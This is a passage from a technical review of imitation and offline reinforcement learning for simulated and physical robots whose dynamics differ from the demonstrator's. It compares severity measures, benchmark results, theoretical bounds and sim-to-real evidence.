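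- The ceiling drop is the fall in the best achievable return from the expert environment to the learner environment. In practice, researchers estimate it from reference returns.

All four are easy to calculate for an imaginary robot that only jumps straight up. Its leg pushes with a constant force over a distance $d$ and then leaves the ground. The expert pushes with three times its weight, so it rises a further $2d$ after take-off. Its motor can supply up to four times its weight. A jump to $2d$ scores 100, and the score falls by one point for each percent the jump is too high or too low, down to zero. From the start of the push until it is back at take-off height, the expert spends a fifth of the time pushing and the rest in the air.

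| Change | Parameter ratio | Transfer loss | Infeasible share | Ceiling drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half density | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half gravity | 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Double density | 2 | 75% | 20% | 50% |

At half density, the expert's push sends the robot to $5d$, so the old policy scores zero, but a push half as strong reproduces the expert's movement exactly. At half gravity, the expert's push also sends the robot to $5d$. A weaker push reaches the right height, but the robot can't reproduce the whole flight because it falls more slowly than the expert. At double density, the robot could reproduce the flight, but copying the expert's movement during the push would take a force of six times the expert's weight. The robot can push with at most four times the expert's weight, which raises it to just $d$.

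Each of the three changes doubles or halves one physical parameter. Doubling the density causes the smallest transfer loss but the largest drop in the ceiling. Halving the density ruins the old policy's performance without making any transition infeasible.

The severity ranking also depends on the measure for the standard robots. In the DARAIL tests at 1.5 times gravity, Walker2d had the more severe mismatch by transfer loss, because the unchanged policy lost 94% of its return there and 27% on Ant. Ant had the more severe mismatch by ceiling drop, because its reference return fell by 14% while Walker2d's rose by 9%.

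A large transfer loss hurts methods that reuse the expert's actions. A ceiling drop lowers every method's return, including that of a policy trained on the true reward. A large infeasible share hurts methods that match pairs of states, so it is the most relevant measure for GAIfO and its repairs. The papers on I2L and AILO don't report this share, but a program could estimate it in simulation by placing the learner in each expert state and searching for torques that lead to the next one.

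Without an agreed measure of severity, the same mismatch can be called both large and small. In the MOBODY paper, Guo and colleagues list HalfCheetah at a tenth of normal friction among the larger shifts, where their method gains most, and later among the small shifts, where the baselines already do well.

### AILO's sweep on Walker2d

Gangwani and colleagues varied the perturbation level on one robot, Walker2d. They kept the expert's mass and joint friction fixed and raised the learner's, starting from a learner-to-expert ratio of 1. As the ratio grew, both AILO and GAIfO earned a smaller share of the expert's return. AILO's share fell more slowly, so its advantage grew with the mismatch over the range they tested.

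They report the sweep as a plot of returns divided by the expert's, so the curves also include the ceiling drop. The results they tabulate for a ratio of 2 allow us to separate it from the difficulty of imitating:

| Change | GAIfO, share of expert return | AILO, share of expert return | Reference, share of expert return | GAIfO, share of reference | AILO, share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
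| Double mass | 13% | 50% | 72% | 18% | 69% |
| Double joint friction | 50% | 78% | 113% | 44% | 69% |

AILO reaches 69% of the reference return with both double mass and double joint friction. Its raw return is much lower with double mass only because the reference return is lower for the heavier robot. GAIfO, however, reaches a smaller share of the reference return with double mass than with double friction. Dividing the returns in a sweep by the reference return at each ratio could therefore change the results considerably, with a flatter curve for AILO.

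Walker2d is also a favourable robot for AILO. At double mass, AILO led GAIfO by 37 points on Walker2d but trailed it by 4 on Ant. The sweep did not vary gravity, and at half gravity GAIfO was slightly ahead on Walker2d. The results are good evidence of a gentler decline for one robot and two parameters, but the same test on Ant is needed to show whether it is general.

Another way to prepare for a range of levels is to collect demonstrations at several of them. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) sample a few environments with different dynamics, each with its own expert. Their method, RIME, trains a single policy to imitate all the experts. It minimises a risk based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and each expert, so that imitating one expert closely can't simply make up for ignoring another. They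 test the policy across ranges of gravity and mass. They report that conventional imitation from a single environment can fail catastrophically when the dynamics change, and that RIME is significantly more robust.

Because RIME learns from experts in several worlds, the severity of the mismatch in this test depends on how far the test world is from the nearest expert's world. Suppose the experts come from worlds with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal gravity. A test at 1.25 times normal gravity is only 0.25 from the nearest demonstration, and at 1.5 times the policy has already seen an expert solve the task. RIME's robustness is useful to an engineer who can train or hire several experts, but it isn't evidence about a learner whose only demonstrations come from one other world.

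### Results by level when the learner has the true reward

The most detailed results across levels of mismatch come from reinforcement learning on the ODRL benchmark. These learners receive the true reward and 5,000 recorded transitions from the target environment, so their scores do not directly measure state-only imitation. However, they show how the advantage of a method designed for mismatch depends on how severe the mismatch is.

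Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY on four robots at four levels each of gravity and contact friction, and Xia and colleagues tested LoDADA on the same 32 tasks. Both papers include two baselines, IQL and DARA (a version of DARC for recorded data). In 15 of the 32 tasks, the papers list the same two baseline scores but with the names swapped, so one paper has probably mislabelled them. We can instead compare each new method with the average of the two baselines, which doesn't depend on the labels.

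The table also gives each method's lead over the baseline with the highest total in that method's paper. For MOBODY, that baseline is REAG, which adjusts the source returns to suit the target. For LoDADA, it is DmC, which generates extra source data that resembles the target data. Each figure is a difference in normalised score, averaged over the four robots.

| Lead | Change | 0.1× | 0.5× | 2× | 5× |
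|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBODY over IQL and DARA | gravity | 23.5 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 30.5 |
| MOBODY over IQL and DARA | contact friction | 21.1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| MOBODY over REAG | gravity | 16.0 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| MOBODY over REAG | contact friction | 22.1 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| LoDADA over IQL and DARA | gravity | 21.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| LoDADA over IQL and DARA | contact friction | 0.2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
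| LoDADA over DmC | gravity | 3.2 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| LoDADA over DmC | contact friction | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 10.7 |

In every row, MOBODY's lead is larger at 0.1× than at 0.5×, and at 5× than at 2×. Guo and colleagues claim that MOBODY helps more when the shift is larger, and their table supports this on average. They explain that earlier methods penalise or discard source data from regions where the dynamics differ, which leaves little to learn from when the difference is large. MOBODY instead learns a model of the target dynamics and trains in it.

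LoDADA follows the pattern less consistently. Its lead grows towards the outer level in only four of the eight comparisons. At a tenth of normal friction, it scored about 15 points less than IQL and DARA on HalfCheetah, and this deficit cancelled its gain on Walker2d.

The growing leads depend partly on the normalised score, in which a given gain in return counts for more when the reference return is small. On HalfCheetah, MOBODY and two of the baselines scored more than 70 at five times gravity, while no method reached 50 at half gravity. The reference return is probably much lower at five times gravity, since running is unlikely to be easier there.

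### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

Some settings reverse the average result. Compared with the best of its seven baselines in each task, MOBODY trails by 7 points at half gravity and 9 at half friction, but leads by 16 at 5× gravity and 12 at 5× friction. This comparison is harsh because we pick the best baseline after seeing the results, but it still shows that a specialised method can be a poor choice for a mild shift.

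Most of the deficit at half gravity comes from the SRPO baseline, which is closer to state-only imitation than the others. It assumes that good policies under different dynamics visit similar states, and it pushes the learner towards a shared state distribution. SRPO's average lead over IQL and DARA is 5 points at a tenth of normal gravity and 17 at half gravity. At two and five times normal gravity, it trails them by 14 and 15 points.

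This fits the slow-motion analysis, in which low gravity leaves torque to spare and high gravity may require too much. The evidence is thin, because SRPO's lead at half gravity comes entirely from Hopper and Walker2d, and it trails on average at every level of friction. Still, the evidence suggests that researchers should test state matching both above and below normal gravity, whereas the I2L and AILO tests only lowered it.

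Xia and colleagues also ran a graded test in which LoDADA's lead shrank as noise increased. They left the target's physics unchanged and added random noise to the states in the source recordings, varying the amount by region. On Hopper with five groups of regions, they tested average noise variances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. LoDADA's lead over IQL was 33 points at the lowest setting and 23 at the highest. Its lead over OTDF, which filters source data by its distance from the target data, fell from 18 to 5. This is expected, because heavier noise leaves fewer useful transitions for LoDADA to find. Corrupting the data can therefore have the opposite effect on a method's lead from changing the physics.

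### When "hard" is not harder

Lyu and colleagues found that a larger mismatch doesn't always make learning harder. Their example is an ant with restricted ankle joints at the hard level. A nearly fixed ankle leaves the learner with fewer useful movements to search through, and it may also remove some ways of stumbling.

The benchmark's hand tasks show a similar effect. In *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Long (2026) tested two such tasks, twirling a pen and opening a door. The medium level reduces either the range of the altered joints or the length of the altered fingers to a quarter of the original, and the hard level reduces it to an eighth.

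| Task and change | IQL, medium | IQL, hard | TABB, medium | TABB, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, restricted joints | 24.3 | 7.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 |
| Pen, shortened fingers | 13.8 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 38.8 |
| Door, restricted joints | 37.4 | 56.0 | 53.1 | 73.8 |
| Door, shortened fingers | 60.7 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 |

IQL scored higher at the hard level in three of the four pairs, though shorter fingers are unlikely to make twirling a pen easier. These scores are normalised against an expert that probably also does worse at the hard level, as with HalfCheetah in high gravity, so a poor policy comes closer to the expert's score.

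TABB, Liu and Long's own method, leads IQL by an average of 24 points at the medium level, but this lead shrinks to 15 at the hard level. More than half of the drop comes from the pen task with restricted joints, where TABB's medium-level score had a standard deviation of 20 across seeds.

TABB also includes a measure of severity for single transitions. Suppose the source robot goes from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$. A model trained to predict the target's dynamics estimates the reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$ that the same action would have produced there. The mismatch is

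$$\left|\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)-\big(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s')\big)\right|,$$

where $V$ estimates the future return from a state in the target environment. Two next states may be far apart and equally promising, in which case the transition does no harm. They may also be almost identical, with one leading to a fall.

To test this measure, Liu and Long took 10,000 source states and actions, ran each action once in the target environment, and calculated the true mismatch in value. The true mismatch rose with TABB's estimate in both tasks. On Walker2d with a restricted joint, the true mismatch fell as OTDF's distance measure rose, so the transitions that looked most different were, on average, the least misleading about value. A state-only imitator can't calculate the value mismatch because it has no reward, but researchers who know the reward could use it to describe how severe their tests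 are.

### Physics that change after training

In all of these tests, the learner has some data from the world where it will act. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when that world changes again after training, for example because a robot wears out. They run the trained policies at several levels of change without further training, which measures the transfer loss directly.

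A policy was trained on expert recordings from the default Hopper and from a Hopper with restricted joints, using a data-filtering method called IGDF. When the joints of the robot running it were restricted, the policy's score fell by 40.9% at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. With only a tenth of the default Hopper's recordings, the policy lost more at every level. The transfer loss therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as on the two environments.

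Qiao and colleagues designed DROCO to reduce this loss. It trains several models on the target data and uses each to predict the next state for a source transition. It then bases its estimate of future return on the worst of these predictions, with an adjustable weight, so the policy learns to prefer actions that still work if the physics are a little worse than expected.

They compared DROCO with IGDF and OTDF on HalfCheetah. The source data came from an expert with restricted joints. We can recover most of the scores from the percentage losses they report:

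| Condition when the finished policy runs | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered target | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Restricted joints, easy level | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
| Altered body size, easy level | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Strongest adversarial disturbance | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

The adversarial disturbance replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest value under the policy's own value estimate. OTDF leads DROCO by 12 points if nothing changes after training but trails it by more than 14 under the easiest joint restriction, the clearest reversal in the graded results. Qiao and colleagues suggest that DROCO gives up some performance on the expected physics to gain robustness. On this task, the gain outweighs the loss even when the physics change only slightly.

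DROCO lost 19% of its score with restricted joints and 42% with an altered body, both at the easy level. Qiao and colleagues point out that DROCO's source data contained restricted joints but no altered bodies. That may explain the difference, but the easy levels for joints and body size may not be equally severe, whatever the policy.

### Are the gains largest at middling severity?

A method's lead over the baseline will probably rise and then fall as the mismatch grows, because the method has nothing to correct when there is no mismatch, and every method may fail when the mismatch is extreme. The baseline's performance is a better axis for testing this than the perturbation level, because it shows how much damage the mismatch has done. The same perturbation level can be mild for one robot and severe for another.

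We group the 15 AILO settings by how much of the reference return GAIfO recovers: at least 80%, between 25% and 80%, or less than 25%. We group the 32 ODRL tasks by the average score of IQL and DARA: above 50, between 20 and 50, or below 20. The table gives the average lead in each group, with the number of settings in brackets.

| Lead | Baseline does well | Baseline is middling | Baseline does badly |
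|---|---|---|---|
| AILO over GAIfO | 7 (4) | 19 (7) | 12 (4) |
| MOBODY over IQL and DARA | 5 (5) | 18 (12) | 19 (15) |
| LoDADA over IQL and DARA | 0 (5) | 8 (12) | 15 (15) |

All three methods gain least where the baseline does well, which supports the first half of the expectation. A strong baseline only approximates having no mismatch, because ODRL has no task with unaltered physics. I2L's average lead of 8 points with unaltered physics suggests that the lead near zero mismatch is small but not always zero.

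Some of this pattern would appear even if severity had no effect. When a baseline scores low by chance, its setting moves towards the right-hand column and the new method's lead increases. Sorting by a separate set of baseline runs would remove this bias.

The second half of the expectation, that leads are smaller where the baselines do badly, holds for AILO, although its last group has only four settings and AILO leads by 37 points in one of them, Walker2d at double mass. It fails for MOBODY and LoDADA, whose leads are at least as large in such settings. MOBODY's lead averages 19 points, but it is less than 3 in four of the 15 tasks and between 8 and 48 in the other eleven.

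The gains come closest to the expected fall in Hopper. As contact friction rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 2 and 5 times normal, MOBODY's lead over IQL and DARA drops from 26 points to 16, 1 and 0. At five times normal friction, every method scores about 8. Liu and Long report a similar result at that level, with TABB scoring 8.2, no better than its best rival.

A task that every method fails at may still be possible. The 5,000 target recordings for Hopper at five times friction come from a policy with about half the expert's performance, so the robot can score near 50. Ant at the same friction looked almost as hopeless when IQL scored 8, but MOBODY then reached 31 and TABB 63. On Walker2d at five times gravity, MOBODY scored 46, while all seven of its baselines scored between 4 and 6.

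That last result is fragile, because with three seeds and a standard deviation of 21, its 95% interval covers nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100. Guo and colleagues also tested four versions of MOBODY, each with one component removed or replaced. These scored between 4 and 11 at five times normal gravity, and between 29 and 47 at twice normal gravity, where the full method scored 44. MOBODY seems to need every component to succeed at the severe level, and a small problem with any of them might eliminate the gain.

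### What a theoretical bound says at these levels

Theory offers another way to relate performance to severity. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), an earlier paper by Viano and co-authors, studies a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations and then matches the expert's behaviour. It compares two such learners in the same environment, one with demonstrations from that environment and one with demonstrations from the expert's. The difference between their discounted returns is at most

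$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta, \qquad \delta=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|p_e(s'|s,a)-p_l(s'|s,a)\big|,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward and $\delta$ is the distance between the two transition rules. $\delta$ is 0 if the rules are identical and 2 if, for some state and action, they never lead to the same next state.

The formula follows from adding up the errors at each step. No state can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a difference of $\delta$ in the probabilities changes the expected value of the next state by at most $\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The discount multiplies this by $\gamma$. The same error can occur at every step, and the discount weights over all steps sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total error is at most the one-step error times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

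At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $9{,}900\,R_{\max}\,\delta$. Discounted returns lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed $200R_{\max}$, and the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.02. If the learner slips 1% of the time where the expert never slips, $\delta$ is 0.02 and the bound is $198R_{\max}$, just below the largest possible loss.

MuJoCo is deterministic, so if a change in gravity moves the next state by even a millionth of a metre, the two rules have no outcome in common and $\delta$ is 2. The bound is then $19{,}800R_{\max}$, or 99 times the largest possible loss. It has this value at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.999 times normal gravity, so it can't distinguish the levels used in practice.

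*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* also proves that the bound is tight, so only further assumptions about the environment could improve it substantially. The paper tests its claims in small finite-state worlds, where $\delta$ can take intermediate values, and uses approximations to extend its robust algorithm to continuous control.

Xia and colleagues derive a bound for LoDADA that has the same problem. Its term for the dynamics is $\frac{4R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{1-e^{-k}}$, where $k$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two transition rules. This divergence is infinite for deterministic rules with different outcomes, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the term is $400R_{\max}$, still twice the largest possible loss.

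A more useful bound would depend on how far apart the two next states are. Qiao and colleagues use such a distance to bound how much an idealised version of DROCO underestimates the value of an action. They assume that the estimated value of an action changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. If the target's next state is always within $\epsilon$ of the source's, the underestimate is at most $2\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\,\epsilon K$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

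We can work this out for Hopper in flight, where changing gravity mainly alters the vertical speed after one step. At half gravity the difference is 0.039 m/s, so the bound is about $8K$. The bound is about $14K$ at 0.1 times gravity, $16K$ at twice gravity and $62K$ at five times. Unlike $\delta$, this distance orders the levels by severity, with five times gravity by far the most severe.

Whether the bound is informative depends on $K$. The Hopper expert described earlier collects about 3.7 units of reward per step, for a discounted return of roughly 370. At half gravity, the bound is below this return if a 1 m/s change in speed alters the value by less than about 48. This may hold in the middle of a steady hop, but it almost certainly doesn't near a fall, where a small difference in speed can determine whether the robot keeps its balance or loses all its future reward.

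## Do the perturbations resemble real gaps between demonstrator and learner?

Changing gravity is one of the most common alterations in these tests, but a demonstrator and a learner on Earth are subject to the same gravity. Some tests also double a robot's density, which doesn't happen outside a simulator either. The tests can still be informative if these changes cause the same kinds of difficulty as real differences do. Engineers have measured real differences in three situations: moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, using one robot's behaviour to guide another, and teaching a robot from recordings of people.

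### From a simulator to a physical robot

A poor model of the motors was enough to make a policy useless on the four-legged robot ANYmal. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained walking policies in simulation and ran them unchanged on the robot. An ideal simulated motor immediately delivers whatever torque the controller commands. On data recorded while ANYmal walked, this model's torques were off by an average of 5.74 newton-metres (Nm), about 14% of the 40 Nm maximum. A small neural network, trained on data collected in less than four minutes, reduced the error to 0.97 Nm. Its inputs were how far the joint was from its commanded position and how fast it was turning, at that moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

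Policies trained with this network walked on the physical robot. Policies trained with ideal motors fell before completing a step, and so did policies trained with a hand-built motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. In both cases the legs shook violently, probably because the modeled delays were wrong.

The I2L, AILO and ODRL tests don't include such delays. If a torque arrives 0.01 seconds late, a joint turning at ANYmal's top speed of 12 radians per second moves another 7 degrees in the meantime. A demonstrated movement may still be feasible under a fixed delay, because the learner can send each command early, but the learner can't react any sooner to an unexpected slip. The next state also depends on commands that have been sent but not yet applied, so the Markov assumption fails unless the state includes recent commands. An imitator could therefore do well under every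 level of gravity and still fall over on a robot with motors that respond late.

ANYmal's actions also differ from those of the MuJoCo robots. Its policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a controller in the joint turns the distance from that target into torque. Such a joint partly compensates for extra weight without a new command from the policy. For example, a joint that supplies 100 Nm per radian of error rests about 6 degrees from its target when it holds a load of 10 Nm. If the load doubles, the joint sags by another 6 degrees and then supplies 20 Nm. A policy that outputs torques has to change its command. The transfer losses measured on MuJoCo's robots may therefore overstate how much a change in mass would harm a robot with position control.

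Real errors in mass are also smaller than those simulated in the tests. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in the inertial properties they took from ANYmal's design files, which left out cables and some electronics. They therefore trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses by up to 15% and the centres of mass by up to 2 cm. The policies worked for more than three months without modification, even though the robot's changing equipment contributed about 2 kg to its weight and a new drive had a spring three times stiffer than the original.

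The I2L and AILO tests, by contrast, double the robot's density or mass. AILO and MOBODY improved least on the baseline where it already did well, so an advantage measured at double mass probably overstates how much such methods would help if the only error were a 20% difference in mass.

Contact with the ground seems to have been less of a problem for ANYmal. Its simulator used rigid contacts with the usual friction limit, and the policies transferred to the real robot. This evidence comes from one robot on the floors where it walked, so contact errors could still matter for other robots or floors.

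### A gap that physical parameters didn't explain

If a simulator differed from reality only in a wrong mass or motor setting, engineers could correct it by finding the right values. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, tested this approach on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 m tall. They trained policies in the IsaacGym simulator and used two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, as stand-ins for the real world. They recorded the robot's actions in those two simulators, replayed them in IsaacGym, and measured how far the robot's body ended up from its recorded position.

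They compared three corrections. One adjusts the mass and centre of mass of the robot's base and the settings of its joint controllers to fit the recordings. DeltaDynamics learns a correction to the simulator's next state. ASAP learns a correction to the action, so that the simulator computes

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t+\pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's transition rule and $\pi^\Delta$ is a policy trained to make the result match the recording. The table gives the average position error after one second of replay.

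| Correction to IsaacGym | Recordings from IsaacSim | Recordings from Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 mm | 82.5 mm |
| Best-fitting physical parameters | 77.6 mm | 76.5 mm |
| DeltaDynamics | 68.1 mm | 50.2 mm |
| ASAP | 37.9 mm | 36.9 mm |

The best-fitting parameters removed only 4% of the error for IsaacSim and 7% for Genesis, while ASAP removed more than half. Most of the gap therefore didn't behave like a wrong mass or controller setting. The search tried only certain values and didn't include friction, so a wider search might have found a better fit.

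The corrections that ASAP learned for IsaacSim were largest at the ankles and knees, and they differed between the left and right sides. Scaling one parameter uniformly across the body can't reproduce this pattern.

Gao and colleagues also tested ASAP on the physical G1, but could make only a limited comparison. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motions, so the researchers collected 100 and corrected only the ankles, whose mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. They then tested two motions. ASAP reduced the original policy's average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a motion that wasn't in the correction's training data. They didn't test the fitted parameters or DeltaDynamics on the robot, so the evidence against a purely parametric correction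 comes only from simulators.

The standard tests also leave out differences in sensing. The MuJoCo robots' states include exact torso height and forward speed, which the G1's policy does not receive. The policy's inputs are joint angles and velocities, the torso's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, its own recent actions, and a clock that tracks progress through the motion.

This is less of a problem for adversarial imitation if training takes place in simulation, because the discriminator can use the exact state even though the policy can't. Gao and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which a second network uses extra measurements to estimate future rewards during training. The robot doesn't need that network afterward.

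### GARAT: imitating another environment's physics

Learning to correct a simulator's actions can itself be treated as state-only imitation. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, used this idea to develop GARAT. The target environment plays the part of the expert, and the imitator is a policy $\pi_g$ that alters the robot's actions before they reach the source simulator:

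1. The robot's policy runs in the target environment, and the program records what happens.
2. The same policy runs in the source simulator, where $\pi_g$ replaces each action $a$ with an altered action $\tilde a$.
3. A discriminator learns to distinguish the two environments from the state, the robot's original action and the next state. Its output determines the reward for $\pi_g$, as in GAIfO.
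4. After 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the robot's policy trains again in the corrected simulator.

From the robot's point of view, the source simulator now has the transition rule

$$p_g(s'|s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}p_{\text{source}}(s'|s,\tilde a)\,\pi_g(\tilde a|s,a).$$

GARAT can therefore reproduce a target transition only if some action produces it in the source. For example, one test doubles the gravity acting on Ant, and no action can make an airborne ant in the source fall twice as fast. Desai and colleagues' theory assumes that a perfect $\pi_g$ exists, which isn't true here, but GARAT still transferred a competent policy. ASAP has the same limitation because it also corrects only the actions.

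Desai and colleagues tested seven changes:

| Robot and property | Source | Target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, pendulum mass | 4.89 | 100 | 20× |
| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 6.0 | 1.7× |
| Hopper, foot friction | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1× |
| HalfCheetah, total mass | 14 | 20 | 1.4× |
| Walker, torso mass | 3.53 | 10 | 2.8× |
| Ant, gravity | 4.91 | 9.81 | 2× |
| Minitaur, motor torque against current | linear | non-linear | – |

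In most of these tests, GARAT used a few thousand transitions from the target environment and did about as well as a policy trained there for a million. It outperformed the earlier methods in every test except Hopper with higher friction. Most methods did well on that test, as one would expect when friction changes by only 10%.

The two torso tests are more like carrying a payload than the doubled-density test is. Extra mass in the torso raises the robot's centre of mass and leaves the legs as light as before. The forces don't all grow by the same factor, so we can't use the argument that the expert's path stays feasible with proportionally larger torques.

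The Minitaur test comes closest to a real gap because its target is a simulator that engineers carefully matched to the physical Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. GARAT achieved more than 80% of the best performance there with 1,000 target transitions. GAT, the earlier method GARAT builds on, reached at most 50% with 10,000. However, all seven targets, including this one, are simulators.

### Damaged robots and robots with fewer joints

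Altered bodies have clearer real counterparts. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a physical six-legged robot and measured how fast it could still walk. They first ran a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot, then let it search for a better one.

The search starts from a map of about 13,000 gaits found in advance by simulating the intact robot. After the damage, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and updates its predictions for similar gaits. It repeats this until a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed it still predicts. For the four kinds of damage, this typically took eight trials and about a minute.

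The speeds below are in metres per second, and those for the adapted gaits are medians. Transfer loss and ceiling drop are measured here in speed instead of return. The ceiling drop is an estimate because it compares only the best gaits the search found before and after the damage.

| Robot | Standard gait | Adapted gait | Transfer loss | Ceiling drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | – | – |
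| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 | 83% | 25% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 88% | 31% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 83% | 34% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 79% | 47% |

The standard gait fails about equally badly in all four cases, although losing two legs reduces the achievable speed almost twice as much as shortening one. So on hardware, as in simulation, cases with similar transfer loss can have different ceiling drops.

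The half-length leg is a real version of ODRL's medium morphology shift, and the unpowered leg is one of a dead motor. But a six-legged robot can keep its balance after losing a leg much more easily than Hopper or Walker2d can, so the simulated tests probably involve more falling. The robot also measured its speed during the search, so it effectively had the true reward. The results show that fast gaits existed for the damaged bodies, but not that an imitator could have found them from a healthy robot's demonstrations.

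Cully and colleagues also tested 14 faults on a physical arm with eight joints. In some, a joint was stuck at 45 degrees, like the locked joints in simulation. In others, a joint kept its full range of movement but was always 45 degrees away from its commanded position. ODRL has no equivalent of this offset.

In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) tested imitation on a physical Franka Panda arm, which had to place a book in the empty part of a shelf without hitting the books already there. With all seven joints, the arm could go around those books or over them. The learner used only three joints and could move only in a plane, so it had to go over them. It was given 43 demonstrations from the seven-joint version and five from a three-joint version like itself.

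Cao and colleagues first train a separate policy to follow each demonstration as closely as the learner's body allows. They then give the demonstration the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\sum_t\gamma^t d_t-C}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the learner's state and the demonstrated one at step $t$. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the easiest demonstration to 1, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall. If the total distance for a demonstration is $3\sigma$ larger than for the easiest one, its weight is about 0.05. Suppose that were true of all 43 seven-joint demonstrations, while the other five had a weight of 1. The five would then supply 70% of the training samples instead of 10%.

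Over 100 trials, the method had a significantly higher success rate than the baselines, including a state-based version of GAIL. But a method could succeed here by finding the five demonstrations from the learner's own dynamics and ignoring the rest. Training on those five alone would show how much the other 43 contributed.

Using the same arm in both roles also removed many of the differences between separately built robots, such as their motors, sensors and weight. The program calculated joint movements from the desired path of the gripper, so the test mainly showed which paths the arm could follow and gave little evidence about adapting to different forces. An earlier paper by Cao and Sadigh, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021), considers the same pair of arms but also allows poor demonstrations, so it weights demonstrations by quality as well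 as feasibility.

### From a person to a humanoid robot

People and robots differ in shape, strength and number of joints. Most altered-physics tests avoid these problems by giving both robots the same state variables. ASAP deals with many of them before imitation begins, by converting human movement into robot movement, a process called retargeting:

1. A program reconstructs the person's three-dimensional movement from video, using a standard model of the human body with adjustable proportions.
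2. A simulated character tries to imitate the movement. If it fails, the researchers discard the movement as physically implausible.
3. The program changes the proportions of the human model to match the robot as closely as possible, comparing 12 body parts.
4. It adjusts the robot's pose to bring these parts close to the corresponding parts of the model.

After this, the learner has a reference for its own joints. A morphology shift in ODRL is harder in this respect, because nobody converts the demonstrator's joint angles to suit the learner's new limbs. A retargeted movement may still be dynamically impossible for the robot, because the character in step 2 has a human body and step 4 compares only positions.

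This gives altered gravity an indirect real-world counterpart. Suppose a G1 copies a person 1.8 m tall, so the robot is 0.75 times the person's height. If retargeting shrinks a jump by this factor but keeps its timing, the body in the reference accelerates downwards at 0.75 times normal gravity. The real robot falls under normal gravity, so it faces the same problem as a learner with $1/0.75 = 1.33$ times the demonstrator's gravity. To perform the smaller jump naturally, it would have to move about 15% faster than the reference.

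The same calculation gives the robot's height for each gravity level in the tests, assuming the same person and no change in timing:

| Learner's gravity in the test | Height of the equivalent robot |
|---|---|
| 0.1× | 18 m |
| 0.5× | 3.6 m |
| 1.33× | 1.35 m |
| 1.5× | 1.2 m |
| 2× | 0.9 m |
| 5× | 0.36 m |

By this measure, the half-gravity setting used for I2L and AILO corresponds to a robot twice the height of its demonstrator. A humanoid smaller than a person needs tests above normal gravity, so the HIDIL and DARAIL tests, at 1.5 times normal gravity, match it much more closely.

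If retargeting instead keeps the jump at its original height, the robot falls at the right rate but has to jump higher for its size. Suppose the person pushes off with a force of three times their weight, and the robot pushes over only 0.75 times the distance. The robot then needs a force of about 3.7 times its own weight to reach the same height. This is a problem of motor strength, more like the double-density tests than the gravity tests.

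Gao and colleagues' learner also can't slow down or speed up to suit its body, because its reward compares it with a particular moment in the reference. GAIL-S and GAIfO don't tie the learner to the reference's timing, so it can change its rhythm, although their discriminators still detect the different velocities. To make training easier, Gao and colleagues at first let the robot stray up to 1.5 m from the reference before ending an episode, then gradually tighten this limit to 0.3 m. Without the looser limit at the start, a policy learning to jump often fails early and learns to stay on the ground.

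### What single changes leave out

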